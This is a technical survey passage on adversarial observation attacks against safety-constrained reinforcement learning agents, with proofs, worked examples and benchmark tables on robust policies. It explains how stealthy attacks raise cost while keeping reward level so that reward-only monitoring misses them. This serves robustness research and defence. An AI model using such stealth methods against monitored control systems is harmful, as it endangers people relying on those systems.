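Their second attack is less obvious. The maximum-reward adversary helps the agent earn as much as possible:

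$$\nu_{\mathrm{MR}}\in\arg\max_\nu V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0).$$

This can be harmful because of tempting policies, which earn more reward than $\pi^*$, the best feasible policy when observations are true. Every tempting policy exceeds the budget, since otherwise $\pi^*$ would not be the best feasible policy. In the road example, a policy is tempting if $(x+y)/2>0.6$. Always driving fast is tempting, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.5. Driving fast only on blocked roads has the same cost but a reward of 0.5, so it exceeds the budget without being tempting.

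Liu and colleagues call an attack effective if it raises the cost and stealthy if it does not lower the reward. They do not count unusually high reward as suspicious, reasoning that operators normally set alarms for poor performance. For example, a vehicle that arrives early may not attract attention as a late one would.

By their Proposition 1, the maximum-reward adversary's attack on the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is both stealthy and effective if the perturbation sets are large enough for the attack to raise the policy's reward above $V_r^{\pi^*}(\mu_0)$. The proof uses the fact that the attacked policy $\pi^*\circ\nu_{\mathrm{MR}}$ is itself a policy in the original CMDP. Its reward is higher than that of $\pi^*$, so it is tempting and exceeds the cost budget. Since $\pi^*$ was within the budget, the attack must have raised the cost.

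The proposition does not quantify the rise in cost, and it depends on $\pi^*$ being optimal. The cautious road policy $x=0.2$, $y=0$ is robustly feasible, so an adversary that always shows "clear" doubles the policy's reward but cannot push its cost over the budget.

For the unattacked optimum, $x=1$ and $y=0.2$, one can simply list the four deterministic adversaries and their effects per step:

| Labels the adversary shows | Reward | Cost |
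|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Always "clear" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Always "blocked" | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Always swapped | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The maximum-reward attack always shows "clear". It raises the reward to 1 and the cost to 0.5, five times the budget. Showing "clear" on blocked roads is enough to maximise the cost, so swapping the labels is also a maximum-cost attack. Swapping leaves the average reward at 0.6, so an operator who monitored only that average would not notice the attack.

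An attack that minimises reward always shows "blocked". It reduces the reward to 0.2, but the agent drives cautiously everywhere, so the cost remains at 0.1. Testing a safety-constrained agent only with attacks on its reward, as was usual for ordinary reinforcement learning, can therefore miss the danger entirely.

### Maximising the wrong critic

Applying $\mathcal T$ exactly requires a table with an entry for every state. Robots have continuous states and neural-network policies, so practical attacks rely on a critic, a second network trained to estimate future cost. The critic $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ estimates the discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Liu and colleagues' implemented maximum-cost attack chooses

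$$\nu(s)\in\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a|\tilde s)\,Q_c^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The maximum-cost attack uses a cost critic to search for a perturbed state $\tilde s$. It takes up to 200 gradient steps from the true state $s$ and projects the result back into the permitted ball. The maximum-reward attack does the same with a reward critic. The critic's first argument stays at $s$ because the environment transitions from the true state.

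The difficulty is in what the critic assumes about the future. Written out,

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V_c^{\pi}(s'),$$

where $V_c^\pi$ is the cost when the agent sees every later state correctly. The implemented attack therefore plans each false observation as if it were the last. The worst adversary plans with $W(s')$, the cost when the attack continues.

An appendix to Liu and colleagues' paper conflates the exact maximum-cost adversary with the implemented one. It defines the maximum-cost adversary using the unattacked critic, then cites this definition to write the adversary's value as the maximum in the fixed-point equation. That step is valid for the exact adversary but not, in general, for the implemented one. The theorem about the exact adversary still holds, but a policy that stays within the budget under the implemented attack is not guaranteed to stay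 within it under every attack. Training on attacked runs does not by itself fix this, because the paper's formula for updating the critic still draws the next action from $\pi$ without an adversary.

In the road example, the two versions of the attack coincide because the agent's actions don't affect later roads. They differ once actions affect later states. Suppose a car reaches a fork where it can cross an open bridge or take a rough detour. It crosses if it observes that the bridge is open and takes the detour if it observes that the bridge is closed. The detour costs 1. Crossing costs nothing if the car observes its position on the bridge correctly, but if it observes a false position, it hits the railing, at a cost of 10. The trip ends after either route, and $\gamma=0.9$.

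The unattacked critic assigns a cost of 1 to the detour and 0 to the bridge, so the implemented attack makes the bridge appear closed. The car then takes the detour, for a total cost of 1. The worst adversary leaves the first observation unchanged and waits until the car is on the bridge to attack, which gives a discounted cost of $0.9\times10=9$. With a budget of 2, this policy would pass a test against the implemented attack even though its worst-case cost is more than four times the budget.

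In terms of the adversary's MDP, the implemented attack is one round of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The round starts from the adversary that changes nothing. If the critic and search are exact and $s$ is in $B(s)$, the resulting adversary causes at least as much cost from every state as no attack would. A second round would evaluate the attacked policy and maximise again. At the fork, the new critic would assign a cost of 9 to taking the bridge, and the attack would then wait. In a finite problem, finitely many rounds are enough to reach the worst adversary, but a single round is not guaranteed to reach it.

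In practice, the critic is only an estimate, and it may be poor in states that the agent rarely visited during training. Zhang and colleagues had already found that attacks using the critic from the agent's own training can be suboptimal, and they designed attacks that don't use it. The gradient search may also stop at an observation that is only locally the most harmful. The cost under any particular attack is only a lower bound on the worst-case cost.

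### The 2022 attacks on trained policies

Liu and colleagues tested their attacks on simulated cars, drones and four-legged ants. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries, and incurs a cost at each step where it is outside them or above a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond a safe region, and incurs a cost for leaving that region. The researchers trained the policies with PPO-Lagrangian, a common method that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during learning, and set a cost limit of 5 per episode. They used five random seeds per task and ran each policy for 50 episodes under each attack. The attacks could change each coordinate of the observation by up to $\varepsilon$, which was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots.

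They compared their two attacks with random noise and with Zhang and colleagues' maximum action difference attack, which looks for the observation that changes the agent's action distribution most. They also adapted that attack to safety by using it only in states where the estimated future cost was high. For policies trained without any defence, the average costs per episode were:

| Task | No attack | Adapted action-difference | Maximum-cost | Maximum-reward |
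|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

Every policy met the cost limit of 5 without an attack and exceeded it under both new attacks. In Car-Run, the cost reached 184 over a 200-step episode, or more than 0.9 per step. The car's reward also rose, from about 561 to 625, because it no longer kept to the speed limit. The adapted action-difference attack left the car's cost at 3.7, within the cost limit, and the original version of that attack reduced the cost to 0.04 and the reward to about 501. Random noise raised the cost to about 17, more than either version of the action-difference attack.

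Liu and colleagues tested reward-minimising attacks on undefended policies in four of the tasks, and the results matched the road example. Reward fell in all four, by more than half in Ant-Circle, while the cost never exceeded 1.2.

In Car-Run, the maximum-cost attack also raised the average costs of policies from two other safe learning algorithms, FOCOPS and CVPO, from close to zero to 27 and 23 respectively. These costs are well above the limit of 5 but far below PPO-Lagrangian's 184, so the choice of learning algorithm can greatly affect vulnerability even without a deliberate defence.

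The table also shows that the implemented attacks were not exact. No adversary should be able to cause more cost than the exact maximum-cost adversary, yet the maximum-reward attack caused far more than the implemented maximum-cost attack in Ant-Run and Car-Circle. In Drone-Circle, the adapted action-difference attack caused more cost than either. The experiments summed costs without discounting, which could explain part of these differences. The rewards are even harder to reconcile with exact maximisation. An exact maximum-reward adversary can always leave the observations unchanged, so it should never reduce the discounted reward, but in Drone-Circle the implemented version reduced the total reward from about 707 to 122. Even one round of policy iteration with an exact critic could not lower the discounted reward, so a fall this large suggests errors in the learned critic or in the search.

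Liu and colleagues also combined the two objectives in different proportions and found no clear trend in which mixture gave the strongest attack. They suggested that the result depends heavily on which of the two critics was estimated better during training. The costs in the table therefore show that these policies were unsafe under attack, but their true worst-case costs may be higher.

### What later evaluations found

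Later benchmarks did not always include a worst-case test. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 60 tasks with disturbances to observations, actions and the environment. It supports adversarial disturbances, but its experiments on safe learning algorithms used random Gaussian noise. Adding this noise to the observations lowered the reward of both algorithms tested. The worst-case cost is hard to judge from these tests, because random noise rarely shifts an observation in the one direction in which a small error is dangerous.

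*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) confirmed the main finding of 2022. Undefended policies, including several that Liu and colleagues had released, still incurred sharply higher costs under small perturbations, and in some tasks their reward stayed level or rose. The new attack caused higher costs than both critic-based attacks in 7 of 15 combinations of task and perturbation size, even though it had no access to the policy or its critics. A policy could therefore pass both critic-based attacks and still fail this one.

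In the same work, a test on a small wheeled robot showed how an attack that relies on a critic can fail. The robot's cost critic gave nearly the same value across the permitted perturbations, and following its gradient mainly made the robot slow down. This gradient attack drove the robot off the track in 3 of 10 runs, compared with 17 of 19 for the attack built from demonstrations. The gradient attack used a critic of states alone, because the robot's policy did not have the kind of critic that Liu and colleagues' attacks require.

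## Whether an optimal robust policy exists, and what it looks like

For a fixed policy, one adversary is worst from every starting state. Choosing the policy is harder, because each change to it also changes the adversary's best reply. In general, no single policy is best under attack from every starting state, even without a cost constraint. For a given starting distribution, however, an optimal robust policy does exist if there are finitely many states and actions and at least one policy is robustly feasible.

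### Three states and no best policy

The counterexample of Zhang and colleagues has three states in a circle, no cost and a discount factor of 0.99. Action 1 keeps the agent where it is, and action 2 moves it to the next state. The agent earns 1 for leaving state 1, for staying in state 2 and for staying in state 3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary can show any state in place of any other. (The transitions printed in the paper's appendix have action 1 lead from state 2 to state 3 and back. Under those transitions the agent could never collect the printed rewards for staying, and the printed values fit only the version described here.)

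With true observations, the best policy leaves state 1 and then stays, which has a value of 100 from every state. Under attack, it earns nothing. The adversary shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, so the agent stays, and shows state 1 everywhere else, so the agent moves. The same attack works on all six of the eight deterministic policies that stay when shown one state and move when shown another. The other two ignore their observations. The table gives the worst-case values of several policies. Its last row is an addition to the paper's example.

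| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for true observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

No deterministic policy reaches 50 from all three states, so tossing a fair coin does better than each of them from at least one state. This is Theorem 3 of Zhang and colleagues. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, for any randomised policy there is a deterministic one that does at least as well from every state.

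Their Theorem 4 is that no memoryless policy, randomised or not, is best from every state. A policy that was best from every state would have to match the 100 that always staying earns from states 2 and 3, so it would have to stay whenever it saw either label. It would also have to earn something from state 1, as the coin does, so it would sometimes have to move on when it saw the label "state 1". But then the adversary could show "state 1" in states 2 and 3, so the agent would sometimes leave them and its value there would fall below 100.

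Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of optimality probably does not suit the SA-MDP. They suggest looking for another definition or for policies that use the history.

### An optimum for a fixed start

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* follows the first suggestion with a "robust agent policy", which maximises the worst-case value averaged over the starting distribution. It also gives a counterexample with two agents and two states. One joint policy has worst-case values of 0 from the first state and 100 from the second, while another has 50 from each. Neither is better from both states, but the first policy is optimal if the process always starts in the second state.

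The best policy also depends on the starting state in the three-state example. If the process is equally likely to start in any of the three states, always staying earns 66.7 on average, and no memoryless policy earns more. If it starts in state 1, always staying earns nothing, while staying with probability 0.9 earns 60.7, which is about the most a memoryless policy can achieve. No policy gains by using its observations here, because the adversary can show the same label at every step. The agent then earns only what it would earn by always acting as it does on that label.

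The same paper proves that a robust agent policy exists when states and actions are finite, but its model has no cost. Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues covers costs, but it proves that worst-case attackers exist for a given policy, not that an optimal robust policy exists. The proof below and the results on randomisation and mixtures after it are original derivations from standard facts.

In an SA-CMDP with finitely many states and actions, a memoryless policy is a table of probabilities in which each row adds up to 1. The set of all such tables is closed and bounded, and therefore compact, so every continuous function on it attains its maximum.

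Next, fix one adversary $\nu$. Let $P_{\pi\circ\nu}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the attacked policy, and let $f_{\pi\circ\nu}$ be the vector of expected rewards or costs per step. Then

$$V_f^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)=\mu_0^{\top}\,(I-\gamma P_{\pi\circ\nu})^{-1}f_{\pi\circ\nu}.$$

The entries of $P_{\pi\circ\nu}$ and $f_{\pi\circ\nu}$ are linear in the policy's probabilities, and the inverse always exists because $\gamma<1$. The value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials whose denominator is never zero, so it is continuous in $\pi$.

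For each memoryless policy, some deterministic adversary is worst, and there are only finitely many deterministic adversaries. The worst-case cost is thus the maximum of finitely many continuous functions of the policy, and the worst-case reward is the minimum of finitely many, so both are continuous. The robustly feasible policies are those whose worst-case cost is at most $\kappa$. They form a closed subset of the compact set of memoryless policies, so this subset is also compact. If it is not empty, some policy in it maximizes the worst-case reward.

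An optimal robust agent policy still exists under a cost constraint, with the added condition that some policy must be robustly feasible. The proof also works if the designer measures the reward without an attack, since that reward is continuous too.

An optimal robust policy is less certain to exist when a single cost-maximising adversary determines both reward and cost. A small change in the policy can make that adversary switch from one observation to another, which makes the reward jump. Suppose each step puts the agent in a left or a right state with equal probability. Action $a$ earns a reward of 1 in the left state, and action $b$ earns 1 in the right state. Both actions have a cost of 1 in the left state and 0 in the right state, while action $c$ always has zero reward and zero cost. The agent always sees "right" in the right state, but the adversary can show it either label in the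 left state. The cost budget is large enough that it never constrains the policy.

Suppose the agent chooses $a$ when shown "left", and when shown "right" chooses $b$ with probability $1-\eta$ and $c$ with probability $\eta$. For any $\eta>0$, the adversary causes more cost on the left by showing "left", and the agent earns $1-\eta/2$ per step. At $\eta=0$ both labels cause the same cost, and an adversary that breaks ties against the agent shows "right", which halves the reward. The agent can earn a reward arbitrarily close to 1 but cannot reach 1, so no optimal policy exists. If the adversary breaks ties in the agent's favour, an optimal policy exists.

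Proving that an optimal robust policy exists in a continuous state space requires further assumptions, because the set of adversaries is then infinite and the set of all policies is usually not compact in a useful sense.

### When no policy is robustly feasible

An attack can make a budget impossible to meet, even if a policy could meet it without the attack. Suppose that in the road example, driving slowly on a clear road also costs 1, because other cars may hit the agent from behind. With true labels, an agent that drives fast on clear roads and slowly on blocked ones has no cost. If the adversary always shows "clear", the agent drives fast with the same probability $x$ on both kinds of road. Its cost is then $(1-x)/2+x/2=0.5$ per step for any $x$, so no policy can keep the worst-case cost within the budget of 0.1.

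The robust problem then has no solution, and a Lagrangian method will not converge. Every policy exceeds the budget by at least some fixed amount, so raising the multiplier $\lambda$ always lowers the dual bound, and the method can keep raising it without limit. The worst-case cost is still continuous on a compact set, so some policy minimises it, and that minimum is the smallest budget the agent can guarantee. Further training cannot lower this minimum, so a designer who finds it too high has to accept a larger budget or buy a better sensor.

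To show that the feasible set is not empty, the designer can look for a single action that keeps the cost within the budget when it is always chosen. The adversary can only change what a policy observes, so a policy that ignores its observations has a worst-case cost equal to its ordinary cost. Computing the cost of always choosing an action takes one system of linear equations per action. On the original road, always driving slowly has zero cost, which is within the budget.

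A problem that fails this test may still have a robust policy that meets the budget, because when the sensor's errors are small, a policy can use its observations to meet a budget that no constant action could. In a finer version of the test, two observations are linked if the adversary can show both of them in the same state, and observations connected by a chain of links form a group. A policy that acts identically within each group is immune to attack, because the adversary can never move an observation out of its group. For example, if a car's position error can confuse neighbouring points on one street but never two different towns, the car can safely behave differently in each town.

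The linear program for the ordinary CMDP provides a test for infeasibility. If no policy meets the budget with true observations, and the adversary is allowed to leave observations unchanged, then no policy meets the budget under attack.

### Why the best policy randomises

In a CMDP, an agent randomises to use up a budget that falls between the costs of two deterministic policies. Observation attacks give it a second reason to randomise, even without a budget. If a deterministic policy reacts to its observations, the adversary can choose its exact action, whereas with a randomised policy the adversary can only choose between distributions over actions. In the three-state example, starting from state 1, the best deterministic policy earns 33.7 under attack, while staying with probability 0.9 earns 60.7. The randomised policy spends about ten steps in each state on average, and in two of the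 three states it earns a reward on nine steps out of ten.

An optimal robust policy may also have to randomise more. By Altman's theorem, a CMDP with a single budget has an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state. In the road example, when the adversary can show either label, the only optimal robust policy drives fast with probability 0.2 on both labels. If there were a hundred interchangeable labels instead of two, the agent would have to randomise on all hundred.

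This matters in practice when several policies earn the same reward. Suppose fallen trees block a quarter of all roads, roadworks block another quarter, and the adversary can confuse only these two. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the agent's probabilities of driving fast at a tree and at roadworks. Without attacks the cost is $(y_1+y_2)/4$, so every pair with $y_1+y_2=0.4$ uses the whole budget of 0.1 and earns the same reward. A linear-program solver that returns a corner of the feasible polytope would choose $y_1=0.4$ and $y_2=0$, or the reverse. The adversary could then make every blockage look like the kind at which the agent sometimes drives fast, which would double the cost to 0.2. With $y_1=y_2=0.2$, the attack has no effect.

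### Mixing policies at the start of an episode

In a CMDP, it makes no difference whether the agent randomises at every step or draws a deterministic policy once and follows it throughout. But under observation attacks, either method can be better.

In the three-state example, randomising at every step is better than drawing a deterministic policy once at the start. Suppose the process starts in state 1 and the agent draws one of the eight deterministic policies at random. An adversary that always shows the same label turns the drawn policy into "always stay" or "always move on". From state 1 these earn 0 and 33.7, so no mixture of them can earn more than 33.7. To do better, the agent must leave state 1 and then stay. Since the label doesn't reveal the current state, the agent can do both only by randomising at every step.

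In another example, randomising once at the start works better than randomising at each step. A robot faces two gates in a row, and the adversary can make either look like the other. Passing the first gate costs 1 and leads to the second, and passing the second earns a discounted reward of 1. The robot can turn back at either gate, which ends the trip, and its budget is 0.5. If it passes each gate with probability $p$, its expected cost is $p$ and its expected reward is $p^2$, so the most it can earn within budget is 0.25, at $p=0.5$. Using a different probability for each gate's appearance doesn't help, because the adversary can raise the cost by showing the appearance the robot is more likely to pass, or lower the reward by showing the other. But if the robot tosses a fair coin before setting out and then passes both gates or neither, its expected cost and reward are both 0.5, which is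 the most it could earn within budget even if it saw the gates correctly.

The natural class to study therefore contains all start-of-episode mixtures of memoryless policies, including randomised ones. Let a mixture $m$ draw policy $\pi_i$ with probability $m_i$. Its worst-case reward and cost are

$$R(m)=\min_{\nu}\sum_i m_i V_r^{\pi_i\circ\nu}(\mu_0),\qquad C(m)=\max_{\nu}\sum_i m_i V_c^{\pi_i\circ\nu}(\mu_0).$$

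For each fixed adversary, both sums are linear in the probabilities $m_i$. The worst-case cost is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex, and the worst-case reward is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave. Mixing two policies therefore gives a worst-case cost no higher than the average of their worst-case costs, and a worst-case reward no lower than the average of their worst-case rewards. The mixture can do better than the average because the adversary must choose its attack without knowing which policy the agent has drawn. In the road example, a policy that drives fast only on "clear" has a worst-case cost of 0.5, as does one that drives fast only on "blocked", but an equal mixture of the two has a worst-case cost of 0.25.

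An optimal mixture exists whenever some mixture is robustly feasible. If there are $N$ deterministic adversaries, each memoryless policy corresponds to a point whose $2N$ coordinates are its reward and cost under each adversary. These points form a compact set, and the mixtures form its convex hull, which is also compact. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point of the hull can be reached by mixing at most $2N+1$ policies, though $N$ is usually so large that this bound matters only in theory. Liu and colleagues observe that, without an adversary, mixtures likewise make the set of attainable reward-cost pairs convex.

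Convexity also restores strong duality. Let $P(\kappa)$ be the best worst-case reward for budget $\kappa$. Mixing the best mixtures for two budgets gives at least the average reward at no more than the average budget, so $P$ is concave. If some mixture has a worst-case cost strictly below $\kappa$, then $P$ has a tangent line of finite slope at $\kappa$, and the argument for ordinary CMDPs goes through:

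$$\max_{m:\,C(m)\le\kappa}R(m)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\,\max_{m}\big[R(m)-\lambda\,(C(m)-\kappa)\big].$$

A constant action that costs strictly less than the budget is enough to guarantee the condition.

The equation can fail without mixtures. At the two gates, a robot restricted to memoryless policies maximises $p^2-\lambda(p-0.5)$ for a given $\lambda$. This function is convex in $p$, so its maximum is at $p=0$ or $p=1$, and the bound is the larger of $0.5\lambda$ and $1-0.5\lambda$. The smallest bound is 0.5, at $\lambda=1$, but the best memoryless policy that meets the constraint earns only 0.25.

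However, duality doesn't make the problem easy. For a given $\lambda$, the inner maximisation in a CMDP is an ordinary MDP, but here it is a game in which one adversary minimises the reward and another maximises the cost. The hardness result of McMahan and colleagues for observation attacks already covers the case $\lambda=0$ for memoryless policies.

Unlike a memoryless policy, a mixture also requires the agent to remember its draw, and an adversary that watches the agent's actions may work out what the draw was. In the equal mixture of the two road policies above, one action and the label that prompted it reveal which policy the agent is following. From the second step on, the adversary can make the agent drive fast on every blocked road, which raises the cost from 0.25 to 0.5 per step. The 0.25 figure holds only against adversaries that react to the current state alone, as in the SA-MDP.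 Duality still holds against stronger adversaries, since the value of a mixture is linear in $m$ against any fixed strategy, even one with memory, but the worst-case values in the equation then have to allow for those strategies.

### Spending the whole budget

Mixtures first appear in Liu and colleagues' paper in the proof of Lemma 2, which concerns CMDPs without an attack. The lemma states that if a tempting policy exists, every optimal policy in a class that includes mixtures has a cost of exactly $\kappa$. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that an optimal policy $\pi^*$ has a cost below $\kappa$. A tempting policy $\pi'$ has a higher reward than $\pi^*$ but a cost above $\kappa$. The agent can then draw $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi^*$ otherwise, where $\alpha$ is the difference between $\kappa$ and the cost of $\pi^*$, divided by the difference between the two policies'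 costs. This mixture has a cost of exactly $\kappa$ and a higher reward than $\pi^*$, which contradicts the optimality of $\pi^*$.

In the road example, suppose the proposed policy is to drive fast only on clear roads, which earns 0.5 at zero cost with true labels. Always driving fast earns 1 and costs 0.5. Dividing the unused budget of 0.1 by the cost difference of 0.5 gives $\alpha=0.2$, the weight on always driving fast. The mixture earns $0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5=0.6$, which is the true optimum.

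Liu and colleagues add that mixtures are often unnecessary, because in most environments the attainable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set, so some ordinary policy has cost exactly $\kappa$. But that policy might have a lower reward than $\pi^*$, so the argument is incomplete. For finite CMDPs, one can complete it by using the occupancy measure to show that every mixture has a memoryless equivalent with the same reward and cost.

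The lemma extends to the robust problem. A mixture is robustly tempting if its worst-case reward is higher than that of a robust optimum $m^*$, in which case its worst-case cost must be above $\kappa$. If such a mixture $m'$ exists, then $C(m^*)=\kappa$. To see this, suppose instead that $C(m^*)<\kappa$, and let the agent draw $m'$ with probability $\alpha=(\kappa-C(m^*))/(C(m')-C(m^*))$ and $m^*$ otherwise. Worst-case cost is convex, so the new mixture's worst-case cost is at most $\kappa$. Worst-case reward is concave, so the new mixture's worst-case reward is at least $\alpha R(m')+(1-\alpha)R(m^*)$, which is more than $R(m^*)$. This contradicts the optimality of $m^*$.

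The result can fail if only memoryless policies are allowed. Suppose the robot at the two gates earns 0.6 for turning back at the first one. If it passes each gate with probability $p$, it earns $0.6(1-p)+p^2$. With a budget of 0.5, the best choice is $p=0$, which earns 0.6 and leaves the whole budget unspent, even though always passing would earn 1 and is robustly tempting. Any other probability within the budget earns less, because the robot too often gives up the 0.6 at the first gate and then turns back at the second with nothing. Using a single coin toss to decide both gates earns 0.8 at a cost of 0.5.

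A robust optimal policy stays within budget under every attack in the assumed perturbation sets, but it leaves no margin beyond that. Its worst-case cost equals the budget, just as the ordinary optimum's cost does without an attack. If the sensor's errors are larger than the designer assumed, any further rise in the worst-case cost puts the policy over budget. A designer who is unsure of $\varepsilon$ should choose larger perturbation sets or a smaller budget.

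### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

Some work on rewards argues that the difficulty is mostly theoretical. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, accept the counterexample of 2020 but contend that few states in complex tasks cause such trouble. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest reward the agent can earn after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Their consistency assumption requires every observation in $B(s)$ to have the same set of optimal actions as $s$ itself:

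$$\arg\max_a Q^*(s',a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s'\in B(s).$$

Under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack, whatever the starting state, and it can be deterministic. Whatever state the adversary shows it, the agent picks an action that is optimal in the true state. Li and colleagues infer that making an agent robust need not reduce its performance in normal conditions. The three-state example violates the assumption because leaving is best in state 1 and staying is best in the other two.

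How often the assumption fails is open to dispute. Li and colleagues consider a continuous state space of dimension $d$ and prove that, if $Q^*$ is continuous almost everywhere, every violating state lies within $\varepsilon$ of a tie between actions or of a set of volume zero. They estimate the volume of the violating states at around $\varepsilon^d$, which is tiny when $d$ is large. That estimate fits ties at isolated points, but two actions more often tie along a curve or a surface, and the band around it has a volume proportional to $\varepsilon$. For example, if a straight line divides a unit square into two regions with different best actions and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the band has an area of about 0.1, whereas the estimate $\varepsilon^2$ gives 0.0025. An agent may also visit the violating states often even if their volume is small, as when a car crosses the boundary between "keep going"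 and "brake" on every trip.

Taken literally, the assumption is very strong. If it holds at every state, the set of optimal actions cannot change along any chain of states in which consecutive states are less than $\varepsilon$ apart. On a connected state space, such chains link every pair of states, so a single action would have to be optimal everywhere. The assumption is more plausible where states form well-separated clusters, as the screens of a video game may. Li and colleagues support it with examples from Atari games, in which attacks changed the action a trained network chose but not the best action.

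The same paper explains why trained networks can be fragile even if the policy they aim for is robust. It constructs an MDP in which a learned $Q$ can be very close to $Q^*$ on average and choose a wrong action in only a small fraction of states, while almost every state has a misleading observation within $\varepsilon$. Thin regions of error spread through the state space would do this, since every state could be close to one. A policy that approximates a robust optimum well on average may therefore not be robust at all. If the largest error is small, and not just the average, only states near a boundary where the optimal action changes remain exposed.

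In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build this assumption into a separate model, in which the adversary may show only observations that have the same optimal actions as the true state. They claim the same existence result and argue that the difference between their model and the SA-MDP is negligible in complex environments.

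Neither version applies directly to a problem with a cost budget, because $Q^*$ includes only the reward. In the road example, driving fast earns the most reward in both states, so the consistency assumption holds. It then implies that driving fast everywhere is optimal under attack, but that policy's cost is five times the budget. Once the budget applies, robustness also lowers the best achievable reward, from 0.6 with true labels to 0.2 under attack.

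Requiring consistent optimal actions for the reward $r-\lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the optimal multiplier of the CMDP, still isn't enough. With this reward, driving fast and driving slowly tie both at fallen trees and at roadworks, so the sets of optimal actions agree. Yet the policy with $y_1=0.4$ and $y_2=0$ incurs twice its budget under attack, because where actions tie, the constraint depends on the exact probabilities of choosing each one.

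A stricter assumption can guarantee that a robust optimum exists. Suppose some optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the ordinary CMDP has the same action probabilities at every observation in $B(s)$ as at $s$, for every state $s$. Then no attack changes its behaviour, so its worst-case reward and cost equal its ordinary ones. If the adversary may also leave observations unchanged, every robustly feasible policy is feasible in the ordinary CMDP, and its worst-case reward is no higher than its ordinary reward. No such policy can beat $\pi^*$ under attack, so $\pi^*$ is a robust optimum for the given starting distribution. A designer can check this condition after solving the ordinary problem. It holds for $y_1=y_2=0.2$ in the example with two kinds of blockage, but fails on the original road, where the best policy for true labels drives fast with probability 1 on "clear" and 0.2 on "blocked".

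## Memory, hidden states and constrained POMDPs

The robust policies discussed so far react only to the current observation. Memory doesn't help a CMDP agent when its observations are true, but it can help a great deal under attack. In the three-state circle, a memoryless agent that starts in state 1 earns at most about 60.7 against the worst adversary. An agent that can count its own moves earns 100, because it can move on once and then stay forever, whatever labels it sees. In the two-gate example, the best memoryless robot earns 0.25. A robot that remembers having passed the first gate can pass it with probability 0.5 and then always pass the second, which earns 0.5 within the same budget.

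Both agents rely on their starting point and their own actions, which the adversary cannot falsify. If the circle's starting state is equally likely to be any of the three, counting moves no longer helps. An adversary that always shows the same label leaves all three states equally likely at every step, so even an agent with memory cannot beat the 66.7 it would get by always staying. To do better, the agent would have to learn from past observations, and how much it can learn depends on what it knows about the adversary.

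### When the agent knows the adversary

If the adversary $\nu$ is fixed and the agent knows it, the SA-CMDP is a constrained POMDP, a CMDP in which the agent receives observations from a known distribution instead of the state. The probability of seeing observation $o$ in state $s$ is $\nu(o|s)$, which is 0 or 1 for a deterministic adversary.

Such an agent can summarise its history in a belief $b$, which gives the probability of each state given everything the agent has seen and done. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it computes its new belief by Bayes' rule:

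$$b'(s')=\frac{\nu(o|s')\sum_s p(s'|s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}\nu(o|s'')\sum_s p(s''|s,a)\,b(s)}.$$

The inner sum gives the predicted probability of each next state $s'$, and the factor $\nu(o|s')$ gives more weight to states in which the adversary often shows $o$. The belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict future states, rewards and costs.

For example, suppose each road has the same condition as the last one with probability 0.9. A known adversary always shows "blocked" on a blocked road and shows "blocked" on half of the clear roads at random, so a "clear" label is always true. If the label after a "clear" is "blocked", the road is blocked with probability 0.18. This probability rises to 0.39 after a second consecutive "blocked" and 0.59 after a third. An agent that reacts only to the current label must treat all three cases alike, but an agent with a belief can drive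 fast after the first "blocked" and slow down after the third.

### How constrained POMDPs are solved

Treating beliefs as states turns a constrained POMDP into a CMDP whose rewards and costs are averages over the belief. This CMDP is difficult to solve because there are usually infinitely many beliefs. *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs* (Isom, Meyn and Braatz, 2008) gave an exact method for updating the value function one step at a time. The expected reward and expected cost of a plan for the remaining steps are both linear in the belief, so the method stores two vectors per plan, one for the objective and one for the constraint. At each belief, it keeps the best plan whose expected cost is within the limit.

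In *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2011) found two faults in the method of Isom and colleagues. It discards every plan that exceeds the budget at an intermediate stage, although the constraint applies only to the total. It also considers only deterministic policies. Isom and colleagues had relied on a theorem that deterministic policies suffice in some constrained problems with continuous state spaces. That theorem requires the next state to have a continuous distribution, so it doesn't apply here, where only finitely many beliefs can follow a given belief and action, one per observation.

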